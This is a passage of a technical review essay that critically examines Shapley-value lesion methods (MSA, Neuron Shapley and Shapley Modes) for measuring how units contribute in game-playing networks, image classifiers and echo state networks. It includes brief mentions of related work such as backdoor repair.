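The weight w(S) is s!(n − s − 2)!/(n − 1)! for a coalition of s units. The expression in brackets compares the network with both units, with only i, with only j, and with neither. It is zero when the effect of one unit doesn't depend on whether the other is present.

L and D are the only units, so the sum has one term, 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = +1. Fakhar and Hilgetag would call this net-synergy, a name that suggests a joint benefit, although restoring both connections at once doesn't change the score. The interaction is positive only because this change of 0 is greater than the sum of their separate effects, which are 0 for L and −1 for D.

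The interaction between L and D is better described as epistatic, a term from genetics. Kaufman and colleagues use it when one element contributes nothing without the other and something positive with it. L is useful only when D is present, because D causes the problem that L solves.

In the Space Invaders network, the strongest interaction was the positive one between the self-connection and the connection from −4. A handful of interactions were strongly negative, and many were close to zero.

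Fakhar and Hilgetag then searched for more paradoxical lesion effects. They looked for pairs in which connection i lowers the score on average when j is lesioned and raises it when j is intact. Their summary in words reverses this, unless it refers to lesioning i rather than to i itself. They found many such effects, mostly among the pairs with positive interactions.

The evidence for most of these pairs is weak. The 51 connections form 1,275 pairs, and Fakhar and Hilgetag used only 100 orderings for them. If single-game scores had a standard deviation of 200 points and each lesion experiment averaged scores over 16 games, randomness in the game alone would give each interaction a standard error of about 12 points. Variation between coalitions would increase that error.

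To limit false positives, they kept only the interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean. They acknowledge that this threshold was arbitrary and directly affects how many paradoxical effects they found. Passing the threshold also doesn't show that an interaction is real, because if all 1,275 interactions were normally distributed noise, about 58 would still pass.

The second part of the condition is also a problem because it requires a positive contribution. In the two-unit game, D contributes −1 without L and exactly 0 with it, so even this textbook case fails. In the real network, a similar pair could pass or fail depending on whether a value near zero comes out slightly positive or slightly negative. The finding for the main pair doesn't rely on this test, because Fakhar and Hilgetag cut both connections and saw the score recover. The other pairs would need the same check.

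### Lesions and functional connectivity

Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how lesions changed activity inside the network. They recorded each neuron over time and calculated the correlation between every pair, a measure neuroscientists call functional connectivity. Then they lesioned the units one at a time, recalculated the correlations, and added up the absolute changes.

For both neurons and connections, lesions that changed the correlations more also tended to lower the score more. But the Shapley values showed no relationship with the changes in correlation. Fakhar and Hilgetag consider the agreement with single ablation misleading because it "mistakenly adds more confidence" in a ranking they think is wrong.

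Both the changes in correlation and the drops in score came from cutting one unit in an otherwise intact network, so their agreement isn't independent evidence for either ranking. A lesion that makes neuron 0 take over will alter the network's activity and lower its score at the same time, so the two measures ought to agree. The Shapley values describe networks with many other units missing, and there is no particular reason for them to match. A fairer comparison would be to run MSA with the change in functional connectivity as the score and check whether the resulting values agree with those for points in the game.

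### Whether single ablation is biased

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single ablation gave "biased results". A biased measurement systematically misses its target, so whether they are right depends on what single ablation is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure the effect of cutting one connection and leaving the rest of the network alone, its results are correct. Cutting the self-connection is disastrous, and cutting the connection from −4 changes almost nothing.

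The Shapley values are misleading for that question. Someone trying to improve the player might start by deleting the connection with the large negative value, but this would not help. Someone trying to shrink the network would keep neuron 0 because it ranks first, although the player does about as well without it.

Fakhar and Hilgetag instead define causation as each element's contribution to a function that the elements produce together, and they measure that contribution by the Shapley value. Single ablation goes wrong by this standard, but using that standard already assumes that MSA is right. They describe the network as a ground-truth model, and its wiring is fully known, but there is no separate list of true contributions to show which ranking is closer.

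They also argue that the MSA results are more coherent, because the most important connections belong to the most important neurons. This is also a weak test, because a neuron with one very helpful connection and one very harmful one can be worth little overall, which is the correct result in the two-unit game.

The better argument for MSA is that it singled out the connection from −4 to 0, which single ablation gave no sign was important. This finding led Fakhar and Hilgetag to the mechanism. Their practical advice is milder than the word "biased" suggests. They recommend using single lesions alongside other methods to test specific hypotheses, rather than to map which part of a brain does what.

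In this network, ten double lesions might have led to the same discovery. The single-ablation results showed that cutting the self-connection was harmful but cutting all 11 of neuron 0's connections was not, so cutting one or more of the other ten must have offset the harm. Cutting the self-connection together with each of those ten in turn would have identified the connection from −4. At 8,192 games per lesion, that is about 82,000 games, less than a tenth of what MSA used. This shortcut requires someone to notice the contradiction first, which is much easier with 19 neurons than with thousands. It would also fail if the score recovered only after three or more cuts.

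## Filters in Inception-v3 and SqueezeNet

Fakhar and Hilgetag could check their rankings against the wiring of a 19-neuron network. Nobody can do that for an image classifier with thousands of filters, so researchers usually remove the highest-ranked filters and measure how far accuracy falls. Ghorbani and Zou did this with two convolutional networks. Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters and sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. SqueezeNet, which they trained to detect gender from faces, has 2,976 filters.

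Ghorbani and Zou's method, Neuron Shapley, computes the same quantity as MSA, but they wrote their own code and don't cite the neuroscience papers of the 2000s.

That code is open source, under the same MIT licence as msapy. One of its two main scripts runs the lesion experiments, and the other combines the results and selects the filters that need more measurements. Ghorbani and Zou advise running as many copies of the first script in parallel as possible. The code needs TensorFlow 1.12, a 2018 version of the machine-learning library. That version doesn't work with the recent Python versions that msapy needs, so analysing the same network with both tools requires two environments.

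### How to lesion a filter

A convolutional filter uses its weights to compute a number for each patch of an image, which measures how well the patch matches the filter's pattern. These numbers form a map of where the pattern occurs. Filters in the next layer take these maps as input instead of the image, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns.

Ghorbani and Zou lesion a filter by fixing its output at its mean, so the next layer receives the same values from it for every image.

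### Three ways to save time

One complete ordering of Inception-v3's filters would take 17,217 runs, and a reliable average needs many orderings. The algorithm therefore takes two shortcuts on top of permutation sampling:

1. It draws a random ordering and a random batch of 128 images, and measures the accuracy of the intact network.
2. It lesions the filters one after another in that order and credits each with the drop in accuracy when it goes.
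3. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, it treats the network as dead and gives all the remaining filters zero for that ordering.
4. It updates each filter's average and a confidence interval around it.
5. It finds the 100th-largest average. In the next ordering it measures only the filters whose intervals contain that value, and it stops when there are none left.

Step 5 comes from research on multi-armed bandits, the problem of how a gambler should divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Suppose the 100th-largest value is 0.3 points. A filter with an interval from 0.4 to 0.9 is almost certainly in the top 100, and one with an interval from 0 to 0.1 almost certainly isn't, so neither needs more measurements. A filter with an interval from 0.2 to 0.6 may or may not be in the top 100, so the algorithm keeps measuring it.

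Stopping early also affects what the values mean. Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random breaks the network, so almost all of a filter's value comes from removal orders in which it is among the first tenth removed. Neuron Shapley is therefore closer to single ablation in Inception-v3 than MSA was in the Space Invaders network, though 1,000 other filters can still be missing when it measures a filter's contribution.

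The threshold, which the paper gives as 20% accuracy in one appendix and 10% in another, also leaves some accuracy unassigned. At 20%, each ordering divides only about 54 of the intact network's 74 percentage points among the filters. The values therefore no longer add up to v(N) − v(∅), though this matters little for finding the top filters.

On SqueezeNet, Ghorbani and Zou compared their algorithm with plain permutation sampling. Plain sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. Their algorithm needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters and, on average, 8.7% as many as plain sampling. The values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988. Ghorbani and Zou estimate that stopping early gives about another tenfold saving in Inception-v3, since it skips more than 90% of the filters in each ordering.

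The figure of 100,000 says more about their confidence intervals than about how many samples a usable estimate needs. They use this bound on the error after t samples:

$$|\phi_i - \bar{\phi}_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\,\hat{\sigma}_i^2}{t}} + \frac{7R}{3}\cdot\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{t-1}$$

Here φ̄ is the estimated value, σ̂² is the variance of the filter's measured contributions, δ is the permitted chance of error, and R is the range of possible contributions, which Ghorbani and Zou set to 1. The second term doesn't depend on the variance, so with δ = 0.05 it takes about 86,000 samples to bring that term down to their tolerance of 0.0001, even for a filter that has no effect. They acknowledge that the bounds are pessimistic. With a rougher guarantee, plain sampling could stop much sooner, and the bandit rule would probably save less.

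The reduction in computation was smaller in a later application. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) uses the same algorithm on ResNet-18, another image classifier, to decide which filters to protect while the network learns new tasks. Stopping early cut the time per task from 5.2 to 2.6 minutes, and the bandit rule cut it to 1.3. The system's final accuracy fell only slightly, from 54.92% to 54.70%, but the filters' scores varied more than twice as much from run to run.

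For Inception-v3, the analysis took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each, or about 25,000 core-hours. Ghorbani and Zou describe 3,000 orderings, most with fewer than 1,500 filters removed, which makes at most about 4.5 million runs. They report 45 million, so one of these figures must be off by a factor of ten.

Three thousand orderings are also too few for the stated guarantee. After that many, the error bound is still at least 0.23 percentage points, while the tolerance is 0.01 and the average filter is worth only about 0.004. The run therefore can't have reliably separated the 100th filter from the 101st. But the main result concerns the top 10, 20 and 30 filters, which Ghorbani and Zou tested directly by removing them.

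### Twenty filters out of 17,216

They split the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in half, computed the Shapley values on one half, and tested the filter removals on the other. This way, a filter can't look important just because it happened to suit the test images.

| Filters removed from Inception-v3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 10 with the highest Shapley values | 38% |
| 20 with the highest Shapley values | 8% |
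| 30 with the highest Shapley values | chance level |
| 20 at random | no change |
| About 1,700 at random | network broken |

Removing the top ten filters lowers accuracy by an average of 3.6 points per filter. When filters are removed in random order, the network loses its 74 points over roughly 1,700 removals, or about 0.04 points per filter. By this measure, removing one of the top ten filters does as much damage as removing more than 80 ordinary ones.

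The result is striking, but the other filters matter too. A random tenth of the network contains on average only three of the top 30 filters. Removing three of them shouldn't break the network, since it still reaches 38% with all of the top ten removed. Most of the damage in the random removals must therefore come from filters outside the top 30, which each matter little alone but a good deal together.

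The comparison with 20 random filters is also less informative than it looks. Inception-v3 starts with three narrow layers of 32, 32 and 64 filters, and all information about the image has to pass through each of them. Twenty filters picked at random from 17,216 will miss all three layers about 86% of the time. A fairer control would pick 20 random filters from the same layers as the top 20, to separate the effect of these particular filters from the effect of their layers.

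### Early and late layers

The top 100 filters for overall accuracy tend to be in the early layers. Ghorbani and Zou show the counts for each layer only as a bar chart, but any clustering in the early layers is notable because the first five contain 400 filters (2.3% of the total). A random selection of 100 would include two or three of them.

To see what the top filters respond to, they looked at the images that activated each one most strongly. They also generated images with Deep Dream, a technique that repeatedly alters a picture to increase a filter's response. The early filters responded to white areas or vertical stripes, and the later ones to more complex properties such as how crowded or colourful a scene is.

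They then repeated the analysis for four single classes: carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell. They measured performance by recall, the share of a class's images that the network recognises. One important filter for zebras responds to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one filter responds to the shape of a dumbbell and another to people with bare arms, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them.

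These class-specific filters are more common in the deeper layers. Ghorbani and Zou take this as a sign that early layers learn general features and later ones learn features of particular classes. This is plausible, but two other factors also raise the share of these filters found in deeper layers. Ghorbani and Zou had first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, which probably removed many of the early ones. The deeper layers are also much wider. The last two blocks contain 38% of the filters, so even a random selection would include many from there.

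### Single ablation and other rankings

For each of the four classes, removing the 40 filters with the highest Shapley values greatly reduced the network's ability to recognise that class. Ghorbani and Zou found that removing the top filters ranked by single ablation, weight size or response size did less damage. They show these results only as curves, so it is hard to say by how much Shapley values beat single ablation.

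Redundancy could explain the advantage over single ablation, which misses filters that have backups. Single ablation may also have had too little data. Each class had only 25 images for ranking the filters, so if single ablation used the same images, removing one filter could change recall only in steps of four percentage points. Most filters would then have tied at zero and been ranked arbitrarily. The Shapley values came from many lesion experiments on networks that were already damaged, where one more lesion is more likely to make the network misclassify an image it had classified correctly.

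Testing single ablation on more images would help separate the two explanations. The paper could also compare against a method that removes the filter whose removal does the most damage, measures all the others again without it, and repeats. Finding 20 filters this way takes about 344,000 runs, less than a tenth of the 4.5 million implied by the description of the full Inception-v3 analysis. This would be a stronger baseline than ordinary single ablation because it removes filters cumulatively, as the test does.

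The paper gives numbers for only one competing method, neuron conductance, which gradually changes a blank input into the real image and measures how much of the resulting change in output passes through each neuron. For carousels, removing the top ten filters by conductance reduced recall to 64%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 40%. With Shapley values, recall fell to 20% and 8%. Recall was measured on another 25 images, so after ten removals the network still recognised 16 carousels with conductance and five with Shapley values. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from only one class.

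Bringing overall accuracy down to chance also took about twice as many removals with conductance as with Neuron Shapley. Computing conductance took 19 hours, so Neuron Shapley wasn't much slower. But Ghorbani and Zou computed the conductance scores from 100 images, following the original conductance paper, and drew the batches for Neuron Shapley from 25,000. Some of Neuron Shapley's advantage could come from using more images.

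*Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding that large weights are a poor guide to importance, although it studies individual weights rather than whole filters. It compares the largest 10% of weights with the 10% that reduced accuracy the most when removed one at a time. The two groups overlapped by about 25% at most, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that removing a single weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, so the true overlap may be higher. Single ablation of filters probably has the same problem to a lesser degree.

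### Training with dropout

If a network relies on a few filters because nothing in its training discouraged this, a different training method might make it rely on more of them. Ghorbani and Zou tested this with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network becomes less dependent on any one of them. They trained a second SqueezeNet on the same faces, switching off each filter with a probability of 50%. It reached 95.0% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the original.

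The Shapley values of the dropout network were more concentrated around zero. This alone doesn't show that its filters contribute more evenly, because values also cluster near zero when a few filters contribute almost everything. The removal tests give clearer evidence, since the dropout network's performance dropped less when its highest-valued filters were removed. It could also lose almost half of its filters, starting with the least valuable, without much harm.

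Even so, removing its top 30 filters destroyed its performance. Dropout trains the network to cope with random losses, but it gives little protection against losing these filters together, because the chance of switching off 30 particular filters in the same training step is about one in a billion.

SqueezeNet's design may also matter, because the first of its narrow "squeeze" layers has only 16 filters. If all 16 are fixed at their means, every later layer receives the same input for every image, so the network can't tell faces apart, however it was trained. This makes it less surprising that SqueezeNet fails without its top 30 filters, though nothing in the paper shows how many of those are in squeeze layers.

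### Repairing a gender classifier

Shapley values can also identify filters that make a network worse. SqueezeNet was 98.0% accurate on the celebrity faces it was trained to classify, but only 84.9% on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), a set of photographs of members of parliament. For black women its accuracy was 54.7%, little better than guessing. Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on half of the PPB photographs as the score, removed the filters with the most negative Shapley values, and tested the network on the other half.

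Removing filters chosen by Neuron Shapley raised accuracy for black women to 81.9% and average accuracy to 91.7% without retraining, while accuracy on the celebrity faces fell only a little. Removing 105 filters chosen by neuron conductance, far more than with Neuron Shapley, raised accuracy on PPB to only 88.7%.

The averages suggest that the repair reduced accuracy for men. Ghorbani and Zou describe the four groups in PPB (black and white women and men) as equally represented. If each group counts equally in the average, then the combined accuracy for the three groups other than black women was 95.0% both before and after the repair. Accuracy for white women improved substantially, so accuracy for men must have fallen.

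One possible explanation is that the removals made the network more likely to answer "female". That would raise accuracy for women of both groups and lower it for men, even if the removed filters had nothing to do with race. Changing the output threshold at which the network switches between answers might have a similar effect without any lesions. That would be an easy control to run, as would briefly retraining the network on the same half of PPB.

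A more recent paper, *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), uses Shapley values to decide which weights to repair in networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network give the answer an attacker wants. Its method, SHARPEN, compares SHAP values to find the neurons that the attack changed most, then traces them to particular weights. The last two layers had the highest scores, whereas the filters most important to Inception-v3's overall accuracy tend to be near the start.

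### Specialised filters or a bottleneck

A filter can be indispensable even if it performs little of the network's computation, just as closing the only bridge into a town would stop its trade. The removal results therefore don't show that Inception-v3 keeps most of its ability in a few dozen filters.

A simple network shows how this affects Shapley values. It has one entrance unit E and 100 specialists, each recognising one of 100 equally common classes. The network recognises a class only if E and the right specialist are both intact. When units are restored in random order, on average half of the specialists are already back when E is restored, so E's Shapley value is 50 points of accuracy. A specialist adds one point if E is already back and nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value is half a point.

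E's Shapley value is 100 times that of any specialist, and the network fails without it. Removing 20 specialists lowers the score by only 20 points. By these measures the network looks highly concentrated, although 100 specialists share the work of telling the classes apart equally. Single ablation would give the same impression, because removing E would lower the score by 100 points and removing any one specialist would lower it by one.

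The proof that Ghorbani and Zou give for the uniqueness of the Shapley value contains a way to distinguish the two cases. It splits the score into contributions from every possible group of units R:

$$c_R = \sum_{T \subseteq R} (-1)^{|R|-|T|}\, v(T), \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{R \ni i} \frac{c_R}{|R|}$$

Here c_R is what the group adds beyond the contributions of all the smaller groups within it, and the Shapley value divides it equally among the group's members. In the example, each pair of E and a specialist contributes one point, and no other group contributes anything. E gets half a point from each of the 100 pairs, and each specialist gets half a point from its one pair. A unit that performs a function alone would get its value from the group that contains only itself. The Shapley value adds up a unit's shares from all groups, so a high value doesn't show whether the unit is a bottleneck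 or does a great deal by itself.

Computing every c_R requires the value of every coalition, which is impossible for 17,216 filters but feasible for larger units, since there are fewer of them. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) computes every c_R for the residual branches of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on ImageNet. A residual branch is a group of layers whose output the network adds to the group's input, so information can still bypass the branch when it is off. ResNet-18 has eight branches and 256 coalitions, and ResNet-34 has 16 branches and 65,536 coalitions.

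The top filters in Inception-v3 tend to be in the early layers, which suggests a bottleneck, because these layers are narrow and every signal has to pass through them. Two studies of pruning (removing parts of a network to make it smaller) fit this explanation. *Exploring Vision Neural Network Pruning via Screening Methodology* (2025) found that layers of ResNet-56 with few channels, or filter outputs, kept a much higher share of them than wide layers did. In DenseNet-40, where most convolutional layers are equally wide, the share varied less between layers.

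*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) tests the idea more directly, in a small convolutional network that detects attacks on internet-connected devices. The experiment kept the number of surviving weights in the first layer constant but distributed them over different numbers of filters. Performance depended on how many filters still had a working connection. This shows that disconnecting too many first-layer filters can cripple a network, but not that it matters which ones are disconnected.

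The class-specific results are better evidence for specialised filters. A bottleneck should affect all classes, but removing the top 40 filters for one class left overall accuracy intact. However, the filters for zebras, for instance, might also be important for tigers and other striped animals, and overall accuracy would barely change. With 1,000 classes, it would fall by only about 0.7 points if the network could no longer recognise ten others at all. Reporting recall for every class after each removal would show how specialised the filters are.

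*NeurFlow* (2025) also found a small set of critical units in a deeper layer of GoogLeNet, a predecessor of Inception-v3. In layer 5a, near the end of the network, masking the groups of "core concept neurons" it identified reduced accuracy to almost zero, while masking random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons preserved high accuracy. Layer 5a is wide, so a shortage of filters can't easily explain this result. The agreement is more interesting because NeurFlow chooses neurons by the concepts they represent rather than by their Shapley values.

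Even a filter with a recognisable function may be replaceable. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) distinguishes between how relevant a channel is to the task and how easily other channels can replace it. In a pilot test on a vision transformer, a type of image network without the usual convolutional layers, the correlation between its measures of relevance and replaceability averaged 0.01. We may therefore learn a lot about how a network recognises zebras from a diagonal-stripe filter that isn't essential for recognising them. Lesioning the filter can show whether it is essential, which a picture of what activates it can't.

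### Later evidence on concentration

In the most direct follow-up, Vahedifar and colleagues also found that most filters in ResNet-18 had low Shapley values and a minority had high ones, on three image datasets. Some filters scored highly on every task. Importance was more uniform in the early layers and varied more between tasks in the later ones, which is roughly consistent with the general and class-specific filters in Inception-v3.

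But this is weak confirmation, because Vahedifar and colleagues show the values as heatmaps and don't repeat the key test of removing the top filters from a trained network. Their network also freezes important filters as it learns successive tasks, so the pattern partly reflects their training method. The preprint also reports at least one main result inconsistently, giving the accuracy for the same ImageNet experiment as 41.30% in one table and 39.42% in another.

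Inception-v3 breaks after losing a random 10% of its filters, but ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent convolutional network, seems to tolerate much heavier pruning. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports that removing 90% of ConvNeXt-Base's channels reduced its accuracy on the CIFAR-100 image collection only from 88.23% to 87.50%. Three methods of choosing the channels gave similar results.

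Pruning, however, is meant to keep the best channels, while Ghorbani and Zou deliberately removed the best filters. A network could easily stay accurate after pruning but not after losing its best filters. The pruning result shows that ConvNeXt-Base has a great deal of redundancy, which makes it less likely that a few channels are irreplaceable. Removing the top 20 channels and comparing the effect with that of removing 20 random channels from the same layers would test this.

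## Contributions over time compared with recorded activity

Ghorbani and Zou gave each filter in Inception-v3 a single Shapley value. That suits a network that gives one answer per image, but other networks produce an output that changes over time, and a single value can't show when a unit mattered. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, illustrate the problem with an orchestra. A cellist who plays the same notes as the other cellists for most of a piece may get a mediocre Shapley value, even if she has an outstanding short solo. If the orchestra starts badly without its conductor but soon recovers, the conductor's value for the whole piece may be inflated.

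They solve this by calculating a separate contribution for every moment. They used this method to check a common assumption in neuroscience, that a unit's recorded activity shows what it does for behaviour. In a small artificial network, activity was often a poor guide to a unit's contribution, but the network's output layer was retrained after every lesion, which makes the result harder to interpret.

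### A Shapley value for every moment

In the time-resolved version, the coalition value v(S, t) is the network's output at time t when only the units in S are intact. MSA subtracts and averages as before, but separately at each time point. One run gives a coalition's value at every time point, so a long series needs no more runs than a single score. At each time point, the contributions add up to v(N, t) − v(∅, t). Each unit's series of contributions is called its Shapley Mode. Dixit and colleagues later extended Shapley Modes to images.

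Suppose two units, A and B, feed an output that adds their activities but can't rise above 3.

| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of A (output with A alone) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Activity of B (output with B alone) | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Output with both | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Contribution of A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Contribution of B | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Single ablation of A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Single ablation of B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

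At time 2 the activities add up to 5, but the output is capped at 3. A adds 2 if it is restored first and nothing if B is already restored, so its average contribution is 1. B adds 3 if it is restored first and 1 if A is already restored, so its average contribution is 2. A's activity never changes, yet its contribution halves when B is strongly active. Single ablation would assign only 1 of the 3 units of output.

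B's contributions average 1/3 over the three time points. Because Shapley values are additive, this is also B's Shapley value for the network's average output. The average doesn't show that B raised the output at one time point and lowered it at another. Averaging the contributions doesn't give B's Shapley value for a score such as mean squared error, which isn't linear in the outputs.

A unit can also have a positive contribution while making the output less accurate, because the calculation doesn't use the correct answer. If the output at time 2 should have been 1, both units would still get positive contributions for pushing it too high. Fakhar and colleagues consider contributions to the output and contributions to performance complementary. They suggest comparing the two rankings but leave that to later work.

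### Thirty waves and one neuron

In the paper's toy examples, 30 waves, one for each combination of five amplitudes and six frequencies, feed into a single artificial neuron. In the first example, the neuron adds the waves, and the contribution MSA calculates for each wave is identical to the wave itself. In the second, the neuron doubles the sum, so each contribution is twice as large as the wave but still perfectly correlated with it.

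The third neuron passes the sum through tanh, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. This distorts the contributions. They also differ from the result of applying tanh to each wave separately, because the effect of one wave at any moment depends on the other 29.

Fakhar and colleagues present these examples under the heading "When activity patterns are causally uninformative", which is too strong for all three. Because tanh always rises, adding a positive input raises the output in every coalition, so a wave's contribution always has the same sign as its activity. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so the neuron can shrink or distort an input's effect, but the contribution is never larger than the activity. msapy's *MSA on Time Series Data* runs a version of the tanh example with 10,000 orderings and describes activity and contribution as "very correlated".

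The study doesn't compare MSA with single ablation, either here or in its networks. The two methods would agree exactly for the first two neurons but not for the third. Suppose the waves add up to 10 at some moment, so the output is almost 1. Removing a wave of 1.8 leaves a sum of 8.2, where tanh is so flat that the output changes by less than a millionth. Single ablation would assign a contribution of nearly zero to every wave, although together they produce the whole output.

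### A network that continues a chaotic signal

The main experiment used an echo state network. Its hidden neurons, called the reservoir, feed signals back to one another through random connections that never change. Training adjusts only the readout, a set of weights that combines the neurons' activities into an output:

$$y(t) = \sum_j w_j\,x_j(t) + c$$

Here x_j(t) is the activity of neuron j, w_j is its readout weight, and c comes from a constant input.

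The reservoir had 36 tanh neurons. The task was to continue the Mackey–Glass series, a standard chaotic test signal whose rate of change depends partly on its value 17 time units earlier. The reservoir received the true signal during training and the network's own output afterwards, so the network had to generate the series by itself. In a 500-step test its mean squared error was 0.0049, or a typical error of about 0.07.

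Fakhar and colleagues lesioned a neuron by setting all its incoming and outgoing connections to zero. They don't report the number of orderings, but in one caption they mention "potentially tens of thousands of unique node groupings". That would fit msapy's usual 1,000 orderings, which would require at most 36,001 runs. Single ablation would have needed only 37 runs, so leaving it out saved very little computation.

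They also trained a second network, with 100 neurons, to produce a sine wave whose frequency followed its input. It matched the frequency but not the amplitude, and its mean squared error averaged 0.198 over 500 trials. If the target amplitude was 1, a constant output of zero would have given an error of 0.5. Activity and contribution differed in this network too, but the evidence covers only three of the 100 neurons, shown in the supplement to the study's preprint, *When Neural Activity Fails to Reveal Causal Contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2023).

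### How well activity matched contribution

Fakhar and colleagues expected each neuron's contribution to be a deformed version of its activity, and activity to still be a good indicator of it. The contributions were deformed as predicted, but activity was a much worse indicator than they expected.

Neuron 32 was almost silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it made a large contribution to the output. The correlation between activity and contribution over time was positive for some of the 36 neurons and negative for others. The paper shows these correlations as a histogram and doesn't give their average, so it is hard to say how many neurons had activity that only weakly matched their contribution.

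The clearest evidence comes from three neurons: the ones with the largest positive correlation, the largest negative correlation, and no correlation. Their contributions were quite different, but their activity looked too similar for anyone to tell which was which from the recordings alone.

The readout weights explain part of the mismatch. Neuron 22 had the largest absolute weight, and its contributions varied widely even though its activity stayed within a narrow range. Neuron 12 had the smallest and showed the opposite pattern. A neuron with the median weight fell in between. Fakhar and colleagues conclude that large weights scaled up the activity. This is plausible for a neuron that feeds straight into the output, though weight size can be a poor proxy for importance in other networks.

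Activity multiplied by readout weight would be a better baseline than raw activity. A neuron that fluctuates by 0.01 with a weight of 100 directly changes the output by as much as one that fluctuates by 1 with a weight of 1. Anyone with access to the network can calculate this product without lesioning any neurons. Comparing it with the contributions would show how much MSA adds.

### What happens between a neuron and the output

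Rescaling alone can't explain correlations near zero between a neuron's contribution and its activity. If lesioning neuron i removed only its own term from the readout, its contribution would be w_i x_i(t), and the correlation would be exactly +1, or −1 if the weight were negative.

Fakhar and colleagues point to interactions inside the reservoir. Lesioning a neuron changes the activity of the neurons it feeds, which in turn affect others. A neuron might raise the output directly while lowering it through a neighbour, so the two effects largely cancel. Its signal might also arrive late. If the contribution were the same wave as the activity but a quarter of a cycle later, the correlation between them would be zero.

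Two related studies support the idea that indirect paths matter. In *Causal Influences Decouple From Their Underlying Network Structure In Echo State Networks* (2022), Fakhar, Hadaeghi and Hilgetag used MSA to measure how strongly reservoir neurons influenced one another. In a well-tuned network, these influences were only weakly related to the underlying connections. In a network with the same wiring but poorly chosen settings, the connections determined the influences.

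In *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (2025) simulated the human brain and measured each region's contribution over time to the activity of every other region. They used about seven billion combinations of lesions. Regions influenced distant regions to which they had no direct connection. Different rules for each region's activity gave effectively the same influences, so the overall wiring mattered more than these rules, unlike in the reservoir.

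Some of the mismatch in the echo state network may come from the subtraction. Suppose an intact network generates a sine wave, and a lesioned one generates the same wave half a cycle late. Subtracting the second from the first gives a wave twice as tall as the output, so the unit's calculated contribution would be larger than the entire output even though the unit affected only the timing. The main experiment is vulnerable to this because small differences grow in a chaotic series. The sine-wave network isn't meant to be chaotic, but the timing of its output can still shift. Comparing the frequency or shape of the output as well would help distinguish a change in timing from the loss of a signal.

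### Retraining after every lesion

The biggest problem with the experiment is that the readout was retrained after each lesion. Ghorbani and Zou avoided retraining, as did Dixit and colleagues. Fakhar and colleagues allowed it because their network otherwise stopped working after even small lesions. But with retraining, the contributions no longer describe one fixed network, because they also depend on how well a new readout performs without the missing neurons.

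Retraining the readout can change the sign of a neuron's contribution, even though the activities and the intact network are the same. Suppose two neurons' activities are always nearly the same, and at one moment they are 1.00 and 0.99. Their readout weights are 100 and −100, so the output is 100 − 99 = 1. With the weights fixed, the neurons' contributions are 100 and −99. With retraining, either neuron can produce the output alone with a readout weight of about 1, so each contributes 0.5.

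Fitting a readout by regression can produce large opposing weights like these when many neurons have similar activity. This may be why the 36-neuron network was so fragile, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

Fakhar and colleagues repeated the analysis with 50 random seeds, saw the same pattern, and argue from this that retraining didn't affect their findings. According to the supplement to the preprint, the seeds changed the random initialisation of MSA, so the repetitions test whether the result depends on which orderings were drawn. They can't show the effect of retraining unless some of them were run without it.

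The researchers' other checks don't settle the matter either. The contributions added up to the output, but they would for any complete ordering. When they ran the analysis without lesioning anything, every contribution was zero, which shows that the runs were repeatable, but subtracting a network's output from itself should always give zero.

One way to avoid the problem would be to train a single readout on many randomly lesioned versions of the reservoir and then keep it fixed. Dropout does something similar during training. The readout might predict the series a little less accurately, but every coalition would use the same weights.

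### What activation strength can and can't show

The study gives reason for caution about methods that rank units by how strongly they respond, since neuron 32 would come near the bottom of such a ranking despite its large contribution. But the study doesn't test these rankings directly. Its correlations compare one neuron's activity and contribution from moment to moment, while a ranking compares neurons with each other. The more active neurons could still usually contribute more overall. Checking this would take one measure of activity and one of contribution for each of the 36 neurons, and the researchers already had the data to calculate both.

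*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this from a much larger network, the image classifier ResNet-50. It compares activations and contributions using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The paper estimates each channel's contribution to the score of the class that the network ranked first. Instead of MSA, it uses Integrated Gradients, which adds up how sensitive the output is to a unit as the signal rises from a baseline to its actual level.

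At every layer studied, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. A highly active channel could also lower the score. Activations in ResNet-50 can't be negative, so activation strength alone doesn't show whether a channel raises or lowers the score.

Melander and colleagues tested the two measures by removing channels. They used a separate small network to find groups of channels that tended to contribute together, and did the same for activations. For each class, they then removed channels from the group most closely associated with it. The network stopped recognising the class after fewer removals when the groups were based on contributions. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy and left other classes largely unaffected. Contributions also worked better than activations in a vision transformer, although the removals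 there were less effective overall.

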